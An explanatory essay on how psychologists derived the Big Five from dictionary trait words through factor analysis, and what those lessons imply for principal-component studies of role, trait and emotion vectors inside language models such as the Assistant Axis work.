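# Lessons from the lexical hypothesis and factor analysis for discovering axes inside language models

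## Trait words, activation vectors and principal components

English has thousands of words for what people are like, such as *warm*, *stubborn*, *vain* and *punctual*. Personality psychologists have long hoped that a few broad dimensions could summarize most of them. Their best-known proposal, the Big Five, includes extraversion and conscientiousness. The work behind it starts from the lexical hypothesis, the claim that a language comes to contain words for the personality differences that matter to its speakers, with single words for the most important ones. Psychologists therefore collected trait adjectives from dictionaries, asked people to rate themselves or others on them, and used factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, to find a small number of variables that would explain why some ratings correlate.

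Researchers now do something similar with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model can write as a pirate, a tax adviser or a ghost, and for each role researchers can compute a vector, an ordered list of numbers that records how the model's internal state differs when it writes that way. They can do the same for traits and emotions. A few hundred vectors are hard to make sense of one at a time, so researchers look for the few directions along which the vectors differ most. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the main direction among 275 roles separates a chatbot's usual helpful manner from characters such as ghosts and bards. That direction could be a property of the model or a product of the choice of roles, and psychologists argued for decades over the same question about their adjectives.

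### The table of ratings

A psychologist starts with a table in which each row is a person, each column is an adjective, and each cell holds a rating of how well the adjective fits the person. The psychologist then computes the correlation between every pair of columns, a number between −1 and 1. The correlation between *warm* and *kind* is close to 1 if people who score high on one also tend to score high on the other, while the correlation between *warm* and *punctual* is close to 0 if knowing someone's warmth gives no clue to their punctuality. These correlations form a square matrix, with one row and one column for each adjective, that shows which words go together but no longer contains the ratings of individual people.

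*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of fictional characters instead of people. The ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers place characters from films, books and television on scales between two opposite poles, such as cowardly and brave. After filtering, the matrix had 2,000 characters and 414 scales, with an average of 26 ratings per cell. The team split the volunteers at random a hundred times and built a separate matrix from each half. The two matrices correlated at 0.998 on average, so the results hardly depend on which volunteers happened to take the quiz. The matrix captures shared impressions of the characters, and Geng and colleagues note that it does not measure what the characters are "truly" like.

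### The table of activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Some of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "bank" can reflect whether the text is about rivers or money. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its values at a given layer the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the usual working picture, in which certain directions in the residual stream correspond to features of the text, and the vector's position along a direction reflects how salient that feature is at that moment. Most research on traits and roles assumes this picture.

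In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng and colleagues studied, each activation vector has 3,584 coordinates. No single coordinate need stand for warmth. To find a direction that does, researchers compare averages. They have the model answer a set of everyday scenarios as a warm character and then as a cold one, record the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract one average from the other:

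concept vector = mean activation (warm answers) − mean activation (cold answers)

Suppose there were only three coordinates, and the warm answers averaged (2, 5, 1) while the cold answers averaged (2, 1, 3). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives (0, 4, −2), the direction from cold to warm. The first coordinate cancels, perhaps because it reflected something common to all the answers, such as being short pieces of English prose.

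The actual procedure uses many answers so that accidents of wording average out. For each pole of each scale, Geng and colleagues combined ten scenarios with five characters who had extreme ratings, and sampled three answers per combination, giving up to 150 answers per pole. A typical prompt identified the model as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. A second model scored how strongly each answer showed the intended pole, and the team discarded the unclear ones. They used activations from layer 20. Of the 414 scales, 385 yielded enough usable answers, producing a table with 385 rows, one per scale, and 3,584 columns, one per activation coordinate.

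Other groups subtract different baselines. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that contrasts answers showing a trait, such as evil, with answers that do not show it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all 171. Subtracting this overall average makes the vector for *calm* depend on which other emotions are on the list.

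Researchers can test whether a vector affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. An activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, varies α from 0 to 2.5. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering changes Claude's preferences. They had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

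Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations and observing how its behaviour changes, whereas psychologists can't increase a person's warmth by a set amount and observe the effect. But steering tests one direction at a time, and a direction can affect behaviour without being one of the main ways the model's characters differ. Some studies also don't include this test. Geng and colleagues did not steer, and they say their results do not establish that the model uses the structure they found.

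The two tables also differ in what their rows represent. In the psychologist's table, each row is a person and each column is a word, so recruiting more people gives better estimates of how a fixed set of words correlate. In the table of activations, the rows are words and there are no people. More scenarios or stories make each row more precise, but only adding words to the list adds rows, so the word list is itself the sample.

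Both tables can still be put in the same form. Geng and colleagues correlated each pair of scales across the 2,000 characters in the human table and across the 3,584 coordinates in the model table. This gives two square matrices over the same 385 scales, and their corresponding entries correlate at 0.77.

### Principal components and factors

Think of each row of a table as a point in space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that takes up most of the remaining spread, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard recipe. For a table X with n rows and p columns:

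1. Centre the data: subtract from each column its own mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = XᵀX / (n − 1), which records how each pair of columns varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the unit vectors a for which Sa = λa. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along that direction.
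4. Put them in order of λ. The share of variance that a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Psychologists usually add a step and divide each column by its standard deviation, which turns S into the correlation matrix.

If *warm*, *kind* and *friendly* each correlate at 0.6 with the other two, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 3. The first component therefore explains 2.2 / 3, or 73 per cent, of the variance, and it weights the three words equally. One might call it niceness. In the model's table of 385 scales, Geng and colleagues found that the first component explained 37 per cent of the variance, the second 22 per cent and the third less than 10 per cent. The computation doesn't name the components, so the researchers looked at which scales lay furthest out on each of the first two, and named them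 intellectual competence and social warmth.

The sign of a component is arbitrary, since a and −a solve the same equation. Geng and colleagues similarly say that reversing one of their scales, from warm minus cold to cold minus warm, should leave the geometry unchanged. Strictly, this holds only if the analyst skips the centring step, because reversing one row changes the average of all the rows. The procedure involves many small choices like this, and most are probably harmless.

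Factor analysis starts from a model of how the ratings came about:

x = Λf + e

The vector x holds one person's standardised ratings on the p adjectives, and f holds that person's values on a few unobserved factors. Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each adjective is tied to each factor. The term e contains rating error and anything peculiar to a single word. The model assumes that these leftovers are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so any correlation between two adjectives has to come from the factors. In the example, one factor with a loading of about 0.77 on each word is enough, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. The remaining 0.4 of each word's variance goes to e. With several factors, analysts also have to choose the axes, and they usually rotate them until each word loads mainly on one factor.

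Factor analysis tries to explain only the variance that the words share and sets aside the variance unique to each word. Principal component analysis summarises the total variance, so its components mix the two, as Preacher and MacCallum (2003) stress in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*.

In the example, each word's loading on the first component (its correlation with the component) is 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the factor. If the list grows to ten words, all correlating at 0.6, the component loading falls to 0.80, according to a formula for equal correlations that de Winter and Dodou (2016) give in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*. The factor loading stays at 0.77. The two methods therefore give closer results as lists grow, and the numerical gap may be slight on a list of several hundred words. They differ more in whether the loadings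 still hold when words are added. If the factor model is right and the extra words bring in no new factors, the original words keep their factor loadings. This isn't guaranteed for components, which de Winter and Dodou write "describe the data at hand", adding that the loadings change when any variable is added or removed.

Lu et al. and Geng et al. both used principal component analysis. Words are the rows of their data matrices rather than the columns, but the choice of words still affects the components because every row is used to compute the means and the covariance matrix.

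### From axes to dimensions

Any table of numbers that vary has a first principal component, even if the numbers are random. Researchers go further and conclude that the leading axes are the main dimensions of human personality, or of a model's persona space (the space that its role or trait vectors span). That conclusion needs at least three premises.

1. **The list covers the domain.** If a list has few words for some part of personality, no analysis of it will give that part a prominent axis. Lu and colleagues drew up their roles with the help of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Geng and colleagues inherited their scales from a quiz for fans of fiction, and even after filtering these included Coke–Pepsi.

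2. **Each measurement captures its item.** A rating of *warm* should reflect warmth, and not how much the rater likes the person. A vector for *calm* should reflect calm, and not the settings in which a model tends to place calm characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could also affect the readings from their vectors. They removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, and still thought it likely that some confounds remained. The prompts matter too. When Geng and colleagues left the character names out, the match with human ratings on a common set of 220 scales was 0.635, compared with 0.775 when the names were in.

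3. **The leading axes describe the thing studied, and not the list, the texts or the analyst's choices.** Someone has to choose the layer, the centring, the number of axes to keep and whether to rotate them, and a different choice might give different axes. Repeating a study with the same list is a weak test of this premise. The figure of 0.998 for random halves of the quiz volunteers, impressive as it is, does not bear on the choice of list at all, because both halves rated the characters on the same scales.

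## The lexical hypothesis and the derivation of the Big Five

Psychologists rely on the lexical hypothesis to show that their list covers the domain. A critic can always ask the author of a questionnaire why it contains these hundred items and not others. A psychologist who starts from the dictionary can answer that the speakers of the language drew up the list, over centuries, because they needed the words. The hypothesis has two postulates:

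1. People who share a language come to have words for the personality characteristics that matter to them.
2. The more a characteristic matters, the more likely they are to have a single word for it.

The lexical hypothesis is that at least some languages, and perhaps all, will acquire single words for the differences between people that matter most when they deal with one another. Lewis Goldberg, who did much of the modern work in English, gives this version in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), but the polymath Francis Galton had the idea by 1884. Galton sampled pages from the index of a dictionary and estimated that it held at least a thousand words for character, each with its own shade of meaning but sharing much of its meaning with others. In 1929 the German philosopher Ludwig Klages put the number of German words for inner states at about 4,000, and soon afterwards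 Franziska Baumgarten published the first classification of such words, with 1,093 entries.

Raymond Cattell, whose variables most of the early studies used, went further in *The Description of Personality* (1943), assuming that language already covers every aspect of personality that is or has been important, interesting or useful. Against the objection that people were still inventing trait words, he replied that almost every new word he looked at already had several synonyms. Presbyterians coined *selfish*, for example, but he thought it obvious that selfishness was older and that people had already had a word for it. He thought most traits without names were too narrow to deserve one, and that social experience had "performed its own factor analysis by linguistic methods". This last reply is a little too convenient, because any missing word then counts as evidence that the trait was minor.

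Cattell conceded one large gap in trait vocabulary. People name behaviour that affects other people, but have few words for how someone deals with the physical world. "If chairs and automobiles and cheeses had tongues", he wrote, there would be trait terms for light and heavy sitters.

Goldberg makes a more modest claim than Cattell. His hypothesis covers only the most important differences between people, so a trait can matter without having a word. It also doesn't imply that the factors are causes. The first of the eight premises of the lexical approach in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) is that personality words describe phenotypes, meaning observable characteristics, rather than the underlying properties that produce them. Saucier and Goldberg compare these words to everyday concepts like height and weight, which a science of physical differences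 needs even though they are only a start. Although factor analysis begins with an equation in which factors generate the ratings, a psychologist can use that equation to summarise correlations without believing that something called agreeableness makes people kind.

The two postulates concern single words, while the Big Five are groups of words. To connect them, Saucier and Goldberg add the premise that attributes a language represents more richly tend to be more important. If English has many near-synonyms for a trait, ratings on those words will correlate and form a factor. Without this premise, the analysis would show only which ideas English speakers have many words for. Cattell noticed that English speakers keep coining slang for being drunk and for being broke, and he didn't think usefulness explained it.

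### From the dictionary to 35 variables

Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through the roughly 400,000 words in Webster's New International Dictionary for a study published in 1936. They found 17,953 that could describe a person or a person's behaviour, and sorted them into four columns:

- 4,504 words for stable traits, such as *aggressive*, *introverted* and *sociable*
- 4,541 words for present states and moods, such as *frantic* and *rejoicing*
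- 5,226 social evaluations, such as *worthy* and *insignificant*
- 3,682 miscellaneous words, including physical features such as *lean* and talents such as *gifted*

Johnson (2023) explains in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* that Allport and Odbert proposed to shorten the list by keeping only words for objectively real, stable tendencies. This would exclude words for temporary states, words that express a judgement of the person, and words like *lean* that have only a remote connection with personality.

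The boundaries between the columns were unclear. Three other editors also sorted words, and agreement among the judges averaged only about 47 per cent. Allport and Odbert decided to print Odbert's own sorting, so the figure of 4,504 depends on one man's judgment of what separates a trait from a mood. They called the trait column a minimum and advised other researchers to consult the other columns as well, though most later work concentrated on the traits.

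Cattell needed a list short enough for people to rate. He started with the 4,504 traits and added a few hundred other words, mostly from the column of states, since a person can be *grateful* or *rebellious* by habit. He removed hundreds of words that were too vague, figurative or rare, such as *haltless* and *macaronic*. A psychologist and a student of literature then independently grouped the words by meaning. After two or three months their groupings were converging, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussing them with other psychologists. This left about 160 categories, most of them pairs of opposites such as *frank* and *secretive*.

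Cattell made each category one variable, however many words it held. Forty-eight words clustered around *talkative*, 24 around *frank* and only six around *clever*, and he decided that these differences were irrelevant to his purpose. On Saucier and Goldberg's premise, the number of words for a trait is evidence of its importance. Cattell still assumed that English covers all of personality, but he discarded the information about which parts it has the most words for.

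He then went through the types and syndromes that psychologists had described over the previous century, and was astonished that almost none needed a new category. Adding interests and abilities brought the list to 171 variables. Cattell had shortened the list by comparing the meanings of words, but to shorten it again he used ratings of people. He recruited 100 adults, including janitors, a lumberjack and a Nova Scotian fisherman, and had a close acquaintance of each judge whether that person was above or below average on every trait. He computed all 14,535 correlations between the variables and listed 60 groups in which every pair correlated at 0.45 or more. With only 100 people, chance must have put some pairs on the wrong side of that threshold.

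Cattell eventually developed this material into 35 variables for factor analysis. Each variable had two poles, and each pole combined several adjectives and phrases.

Cattell wrote that a factor analyst can find only the factors that the chosen variables represent, and that an experimenter can "manipulate the electorate" of traits to make a minor factor look larger. He had noticed that all but two of the investigators who reported a factor of will and character were English, and that every study reporting a dominance factor was American. He suspected that researchers were finding the factors that already interested them.

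### Five factors in Cattell's variables

Cattell repeatedly reported at least a dozen factors, but other researchers who analysed his variables could replicate only five. Donald Fiske reworded 22 of Cattell's 35 variables and in 1949 reported five factors that recurred in self-ratings, peer ratings and observer ratings.

Tupes and Christal (1961), in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, a US Air Force report, compared the correlations among 35 traits in eight samples. The samples differed widely in how long raters had known the people they rated, from three days to more than a year. The people rated ranged from airmen with only a high-school education to graduate students, and the raters ranged from complete novices to experienced psychiatrists. Five fairly strong factors recurred across the samples, and Warren Norman confirmed them in 1963 with a selected set of Cattell's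 variables.

In 1934 L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, had already found five factors that accounted for the correlations among 60 common adjectives. He had asked 1,300 raters to each think of someone they knew well and underline every adjective they might use to describe that person. His five factors weren't today's Big Five, however. Goldberg attributes this to the list of adjectives, which he calls "too idiosyncratically assembled" to have produced them.

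Cattell's choice of variables also affected the fifth factor. He had constructed some variables for intellect, but in 1947 he replaced them with an intelligence test, which he then dropped from later studies. Tupes and Christal therefore had almost nothing about intellect in their data, and they named their fifth factor Culture. Goldberg reports that when later researchers put the missing words back, Intellect turned out to be the better name.

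### Norman's return to the dictionary

Norman did not trust the five factors he had confirmed. Cattell had worked under the computational limits of the 1930s and 1940s, and Norman expected a more representative list to reveal further dimensions. Norman (1967), in *2800 Personality Trait Descriptors*, began with Allport and Odbert's words and scanned the whole of the 1961 edition of Webster's for others. He estimated the full pool at nearly 40,000 terms, but the table he published sorts 18,125, of which all but 171 come from the older list. (He counted 17,954 words in that list, one more than Allport and Odbert had. The PIE Lab, a research group that documents these word lists online, makes it 17,950.)

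Norman's team excluded a word only if one member proposed excluding it and at least two of the other three agreed. Doubtful words stayed in. After Norman's own corrections, the words were sorted as follows.

| Kind of word | Number | Examples | How the team described or justified the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable traits, kept | 2,797 | calm, lazy, nervous | Typical and consistent ways of behaving |
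| Stable traits, deleted | 787 | | Slangy, awkward or stilted, or a better form was on the list |
| Temporary states and activities | 3,021 | sad, jubilant, gambling | Brief or episodic |
| Social roles, relationships and effects | 1,476 | leader, scapegoat, lovable | A position relative to others, or an effect on them |
| Evaluations and mere quantifiers | 760 | awful, nice, evil | Approval or disapproval, or a degree, with no attribute specified |
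| Physical, medical and grooming terms | 882 | chubby, hairy, old | Any link with personality is indirect and best left to experiments |
| Vague or metaphorical terms | 4,796 | canine, humid, oceanic | Listeners would be unsure what the speaker meant |
| Obscure terms | 3,606 | eldritch, gnathonic | Even well-read people would need a dictionary |

Norman's team kept about 15 per cent of the words. Almost half of the total were vague or obscure terms, such as *gnathonic*. Removing the 5,257 words for states, roles and evaluations mattered more, because they include many that people use about one another every day. Norman argued that pure evaluations show the speaker's approval but not what the person is like. The words he kept could also be flattering or insulting, so long as they named some attribute as well. He offered no comparable argument against moods and roles. His team put them in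 separate categories and collected ratings only for the stable traits.

John, Angleitner and Ostendorf (1988) observe in *The lexical approach to personality* that both psychologists and lay people regard stable traits as the most fundamental personality concepts. They add that taxonomies of states, activities, roles and social effects still had to be developed. Researchers who study language models have since turned to these kinds of words. Most of the 171 emotions for which Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors would count as temporary states, Lu and colleagues worked with roles, and *evil*, one of the traits in Anthropic's persona vectors, is on Norman's list of mere evaluations.

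Norman divided his words into 14 lists of 200 and gave each list to 50 male and 50 female students. (Three words were included twice by mistake, so there were 2,797 different words.) The students defined each word or crossed it out if they didn't know it. They rated how desirable the trait was and how well it described themselves and three acquaintances: one they liked, one they disliked and one they felt indifferent about. Only about a third of the words were familiar enough for all 100 students to rate themselves on them, and for about 15 per cent of the words, fewer than 75 did. Ratings of unfamiliar words are mostly noise, so the list was still too long.

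### Goldberg's lists and the 100 markers

Goldberg cut Norman's 2,797 words to 1,657. *Personality Trait Descriptors* (Condon, Coughlin and Weston, 2022) reconstructs his rules. He dropped obscure words and 232 nouns. He also removed a small number of words because students had rated them extremely desirable or undesirable, or had disagreed widely about their desirability, which he took as a sign of ambiguity. He rejected others based on what he called intuitive judgements of suitability. He then put back 13 words in a different form and added 40, nearly all from an existing checklist, for a total of 1,710.

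The preference for adjectives has some support. *Towards a Taxonomy of Personality Descriptors in German* (Angleitner, Ostendorf and John, 1990) found that almost half the adjectives in a German dictionary could relate to personality, compared with 8 per cent of the nouns. Saucier and Goldberg nevertheless warn that some concepts exist mainly as nouns or verbs, and that lexical studies shouldn't necessarily be limited to adjectives.

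Hardly anyone will rate themselves on 1,710 words. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) know of only about 300 students, in the United States and Australia, who have. Goldberg used shorter lists for most of his studies. He mentions inventories of 566 and 587 adjectives in connection with his 1990 paper, while Saucier and Goldberg describe a set of 540 that he chose by familiarity and how clearly each word named a disposition. Students described themselves and other people, Goldberg grouped similar words into clusters, and the clusters formed five factors. In 1996 Saucier and Goldberg analysed the 435 most familiar adjectives on their own, using more than 500 self-descriptions and nearly 400 descriptions of other people, and again found five factors.

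By then Goldberg's analyses kept producing five factors, but the exact position of the axes shifted from one analysis to the next. Larger samples would remove some of this variation, but not the part caused by the choice of words, which he said moved the axes "enormously". He compared the situation to early map-making, where any three perpendicular axes would serve to map the spherical earth, but cartographers had to settle on one set. In 1992 he published 100 adjectives as markers to fix a standard position for the five factors. According to UBC Sauder's guide to the instrument, *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)*, each factor has 20 words, ten for each pole, and people rate how accurately each word describes them on a scale from 1 to 9. Gosling (2003) lists the 100 markers as one of three well-established and widely used short measures of the Big Five.

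The markers let researchers compare studies, but they can't show that the axes are in the right place. Goldberg expected the field to settle on the best positions partly on aesthetic and practical grounds.

### What the five factors contain

Goldberg describes each factor by the traits at its ends. The table gives them as adjectives, with *unenvious* added from the 100 markers.

| Factor | One end | Other end |
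|---|---|---|
| I. Extraversion, or Surgency | talkative, assertive, active | silent, passive, reserved |
| II. Agreeableness | kind, trusting, warm | hostile, selfish, distrustful |
| III. Conscientiousness | organized, thorough, reliable | careless, negligent, unreliable |
| IV. Emotional Stability | unenvious | nervous, moody, temperamental |
| V. Intellect, or Openness to Experience | imaginative, curious, creative | shallow, imperceptive |

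The factors are meant to organise hundreds of traits, and Goldberg insists that no one intended to reduce personality to five traits. In the study of 435 adjectives, many words were related to more than one factor. Words for persistence, for example, were related to both Extraversion and Conscientiousness, and words for perceptiveness to both Conscientiousness and Intellect. Psychologists still disagreed about what to call the fifth factor, which Goldberg considered "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment" given how much they agreed on otherwise.

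### Why the critics came round

Goldberg's history of the Big Five is largely about people who tried to replace it. According to Goldberg, Norman was never fully convinced by the model. Norman predicted that a representative sample of English trait words would reveal dimensions beyond the five. Goldberg tested this with the words Norman had collected and found no such dimensions.

John Digman, an experimental psychologist, first factor-analysed teachers' ratings of children because he wanted to learn to program his university's new computer. He found eight factors, then ten in a second study, and in 1977 he still believed there were at least ten. The following year, while preparing some classic data sets for his students to reanalyse, he found clerical errors in two of Cattell's correlation matrices. He also found that the factors from different studies matched strikingly well when he extracted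 five, but not when he extracted six or more.

Goldberg at first preferred a three-factor model by the social psychologist Dean Peabody, which separated the evaluative part of a word's meaning from the descriptive part. *Thrifty* and *stingy*, for example, describe similar behaviour and differ mainly in whether the speaker approves. Goldberg found the five-factor structure "an aesthetic nightmare" by comparison, because four of its factors were mixed up with evaluation. He came to accept it after spending about a decade analysing one set of adjectives after another and repeatedly finding some version of the five factors. Peabody remained unconvinced, so the two agreed in advance on a representative set of scales and analysed them in seven data sets. They found five dimensions in ratings of people and six in judgements of what the words meant, and could fit Peabody's three dimensions into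 the larger structure.

This persuaded people because researchers who expected three, eight or ten factors had no reason to steer their analyses towards five. But the replications vary in strength. Fiske, Tupes and Christal, and Norman in 1963 all used Cattell's variables, as did the classic studies that Digman reanalysed. Repeating the analysis with new raters and subjects shows that the five factors don't depend on who took part, but it shows much less about whether they depend on Cattell's list.

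Goldberg's test of Norman's prediction is better evidence, since he used a much larger set of words chosen by different rules. But his list and Cattell's were not independent. The PIE Lab found 2,624 of Norman's 2,797 words in Allport and Odbert's compilation, which was also Cattell's source, and both lists consisted mainly of stable traits. The agreement between their results makes it unlikely that Cattell's synonym groups created the five factors, but it doesn't show which factors would have appeared if either list had kept the moods and evaluations. Some psychologists never accepted the model, including Cattell, who wanted more factors, and Hans Eysenck and Jack Block, who wanted fewer.

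### The case for starting from a dictionary

Saucier and Goldberg defend the lexical approach by arguing that psychologists have a reason to consult everyday vocabulary that physicists lack. People, unlike atoms and stars, talk to one another, and much of what they talk about is one another's behaviour. Even if psychologists find errors in these everyday concepts, they will still have to relate their own concepts to the everyday ones.

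A dictionary is also a public sampling frame. A language has a limited number of single words for personality, and lexicographers did not collect them to support a theory of personality. Other researchers can therefore check a selection of these words and dispute it. Nobody can say what a fair sample of questionnaire items would look like, because researchers can write a virtually infinite number of them. Condon and colleagues checked and disputed Goldberg's selection of 1,710 adjectives. They went back through the rejected words and restored 204 that Goldberg had dropped from Norman's list and 847 more from Allport and Odbert's, including *private*, *modern* and *academic*. They also added 57 words that were on none of the three lists, such as *competitive*, *charismatic* and *judgmental*. Of Goldberg's words, 483 were not among the 100,000 most frequent in a large collection of contemporary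 American English.

The old lists omitted many common words, which counts against them, and only a public source revealed the omissions. The weakness is in how the words were selected. Cutler and Condon note that teams of one or two people have usually decided which words to keep, relying on their own judgement. The few hundred words on a list therefore depend on those people's choices, even though the dictionary itself is open to everyone.

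Breadth is another argument. A single word such as *sociable* covers many specific questionnaire statements, such as "likes parties". Saucier and Goldberg report that large collections of personality scales yield much the same factors as single words do. In the 1980s Robert McCrae and Paul Costa used the five factors to organise questionnaires that other psychologists had built on quite different theories, including Eysenck's scales and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. John (2008) makes this central to the case for the Big Five, which can represent rival systems in one framework because it doesn't come from any one theory. The factors also have practical uses, such as predicting job performance. One review found Conscientiousness the most likely to predict it across occupations, although another found the strongest relationship with Agreeableness.

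Defenders point out that the same five factors appear whether people describe themselves or others, as Saucier (1998) reports for English trait adjectives. The two kinds of ratings agree about which traits go together, though a woman and her friends may still disagree about how kind she is. This agreement counts strongly against the idea that the factors merely reflect how people like to see themselves. It is weaker evidence that they reflect how people behave, because the raters have all learned the same language. The five factors appeared even when raters had known their subjects for three days, which might mean that traits are quickly visible, or that the raters relied on their existing beliefs about which words belong together.

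## Axes among the roles and traits that a language model can take on

Psychologists have to study people as they are, but a researcher can have a language model play a chosen character and record its activations as it does. Lu and colleagues did this for 275 characters, and their study is the clearest modern counterpart to the search for the Big Five.

Lu and colleagues started from a common account of how chatbots are made. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and so learns to continue the words of almost any kind of speaker. In post-training, developers teach it to speak as one character, the Assistant, who is helpful, honest and harmless. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play, and how firmly post-training keeps the model there. They studied three open models from different developers,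 Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters).

### From a name to a vector

The extraction method comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. It needs only the name of a trait and a short description. A capable language model turns these into pairs of opposing instructions, a set of questions and a scoring guide. For *impolite*, one instruction is for the model under study to be harsh, and the opposing one is for it to stay respectful. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to monitor and steer traits like sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user) and to detect when further training had changed a model's character.

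A role such as *ghost* has no obvious opposite to subtract, so the procedure for roles differs a little:

1. Lu and colleagues drew up the roles with Claude Sonnet 4, including human ones such as *gamer* and *editor* and nonhuman ones such as *oracle* and *hive*.
2. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation and tells the model, for example, to act as a programmer who loves debugging.
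3. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The team wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
4. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the answers. In a *fully role-playing* answer, the model never mentions being an AI. In a *somewhat role-playing* answer, it still calls itself an AI but shows some features of the role. The team discarded the remaining answers, in which the model refused the role or didn't take it on.
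5. The team averaged the activations at the middle layer over all the tokens of the answers, subtracted the mean of all the resulting vectors, and ran principal component analysis.

The last step used more vectors than there were roles, because the team averaged the fully and the somewhat role-playing answers separately. *Robot*, for example, could give one vector for "fully robot" and another for "somewhat robot". The 275 roles could have given up to 550 vectors, but each vector needed at least ten answers, so there were 448 for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Llama probably has the fewest because it tends to adopt a human character fully, which leaves few "somewhat" answers to average.

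In Gemma, at least 173 roles must have supplied two vectors, one in which the model still calls itself an AI and one in which it doesn't. The table therefore contains a contrast between being and not being the Assistant, separate from any differences between the roles. Part of the first component may come from that contrast. An analysis of only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much.

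### The main directions among the roles

Explaining 70 per cent of the variance among role vectors takes 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for tables with hundreds of rows, though Llama's persona space is clearly more complex than Gemma's.

The three models have different coordinates, so nobody can compare their components directly. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role lined up with a component in each model, and correlated these loadings between models. The table gives a few of the roles at either end of each component. (An *egregore* is an occult term for a group mind.)

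| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation of loadings between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard / engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster / evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith / interpreter, tutor, evaluator | Above 0.92 for every pair |
| Second | chef, bartender, playwright / synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore / procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur, fool | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
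| Third | archaeologist, collector, composer / teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath / hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger / robot, mathematician, virus | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma |

The first component looks similar across the models, with dreamers and spirits at one end and people who review documents at the other. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective minds to fallible individuals. Lu and colleagues label the third component only tentatively, with question marks after the labels.

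Anthropic, which supported the research, took the agreement among the three models on the first component as a sign of something general about how language models organise characters. The agreement is good evidence that the component isn't a quirk of one model. But all three models got the same roles, prompts and questions, so the component could still be a quirk of that list.

A better argument for the team's reading comes from the default Assistant, which was not one of the 275 roles. The team had each model answer the same questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and measured where the average activation fell on each of the first ten components, using a scale on which the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the other nine. Since the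 Assistant is extreme only on the first component, it is natural to name that component after it.

Google also publishes Gemma's base version, which has had no post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained version's answers through the base version and repeated the rest of the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The team concluded that these axes probably come from pre-training. Because both versions processed the same text, the result supports only the narrower claim that they represent differences between the answers similarly. A ghost's lament and a consultant's memo differ in vocabulary, rhythm and subject, and two closely related networks should represent those differences similarly whether or not the base model would have written either text.

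### Traits in place of roles

The team then repeated the study with 240 traits, including *acerbic*, *speculative* and *dramatic*. This time they followed Chen and colleagues more closely and subtracted answers that suppressed a trait from answers that showed it. It took four components to explain 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama.

The first trait component runs from *calm*, *methodical* and *conscientious* to *edgy* and *mercurial* in Gemma and Qwen, and from *diplomatic* and *supportive* to *petty* and *bitter* in Llama. Its loadings correlate above 0.81 between every pair of models, which is somewhat lower than for roles. The second and third components, however, agree much better across models than they did for roles, with no correlation below 0.70.

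Lu and colleagues see the same contrast here, with traits one expects of the Assistant at one end and traits its developers discourage at the other. The rerun is a real test because it changes the items and no longer mixes partly played and fully played characters. But the words also divide into flattering and unflattering ones. Psychologists would file *methodical* under Conscientiousness and *supportive* under Agreeableness, and people approve of both. Since developers train the Assistant to behave in ways people approve of, an evaluative factor and an Assistant component would have nearly the same words at their ends, so we can't tell from the list of traits which of the two this is.

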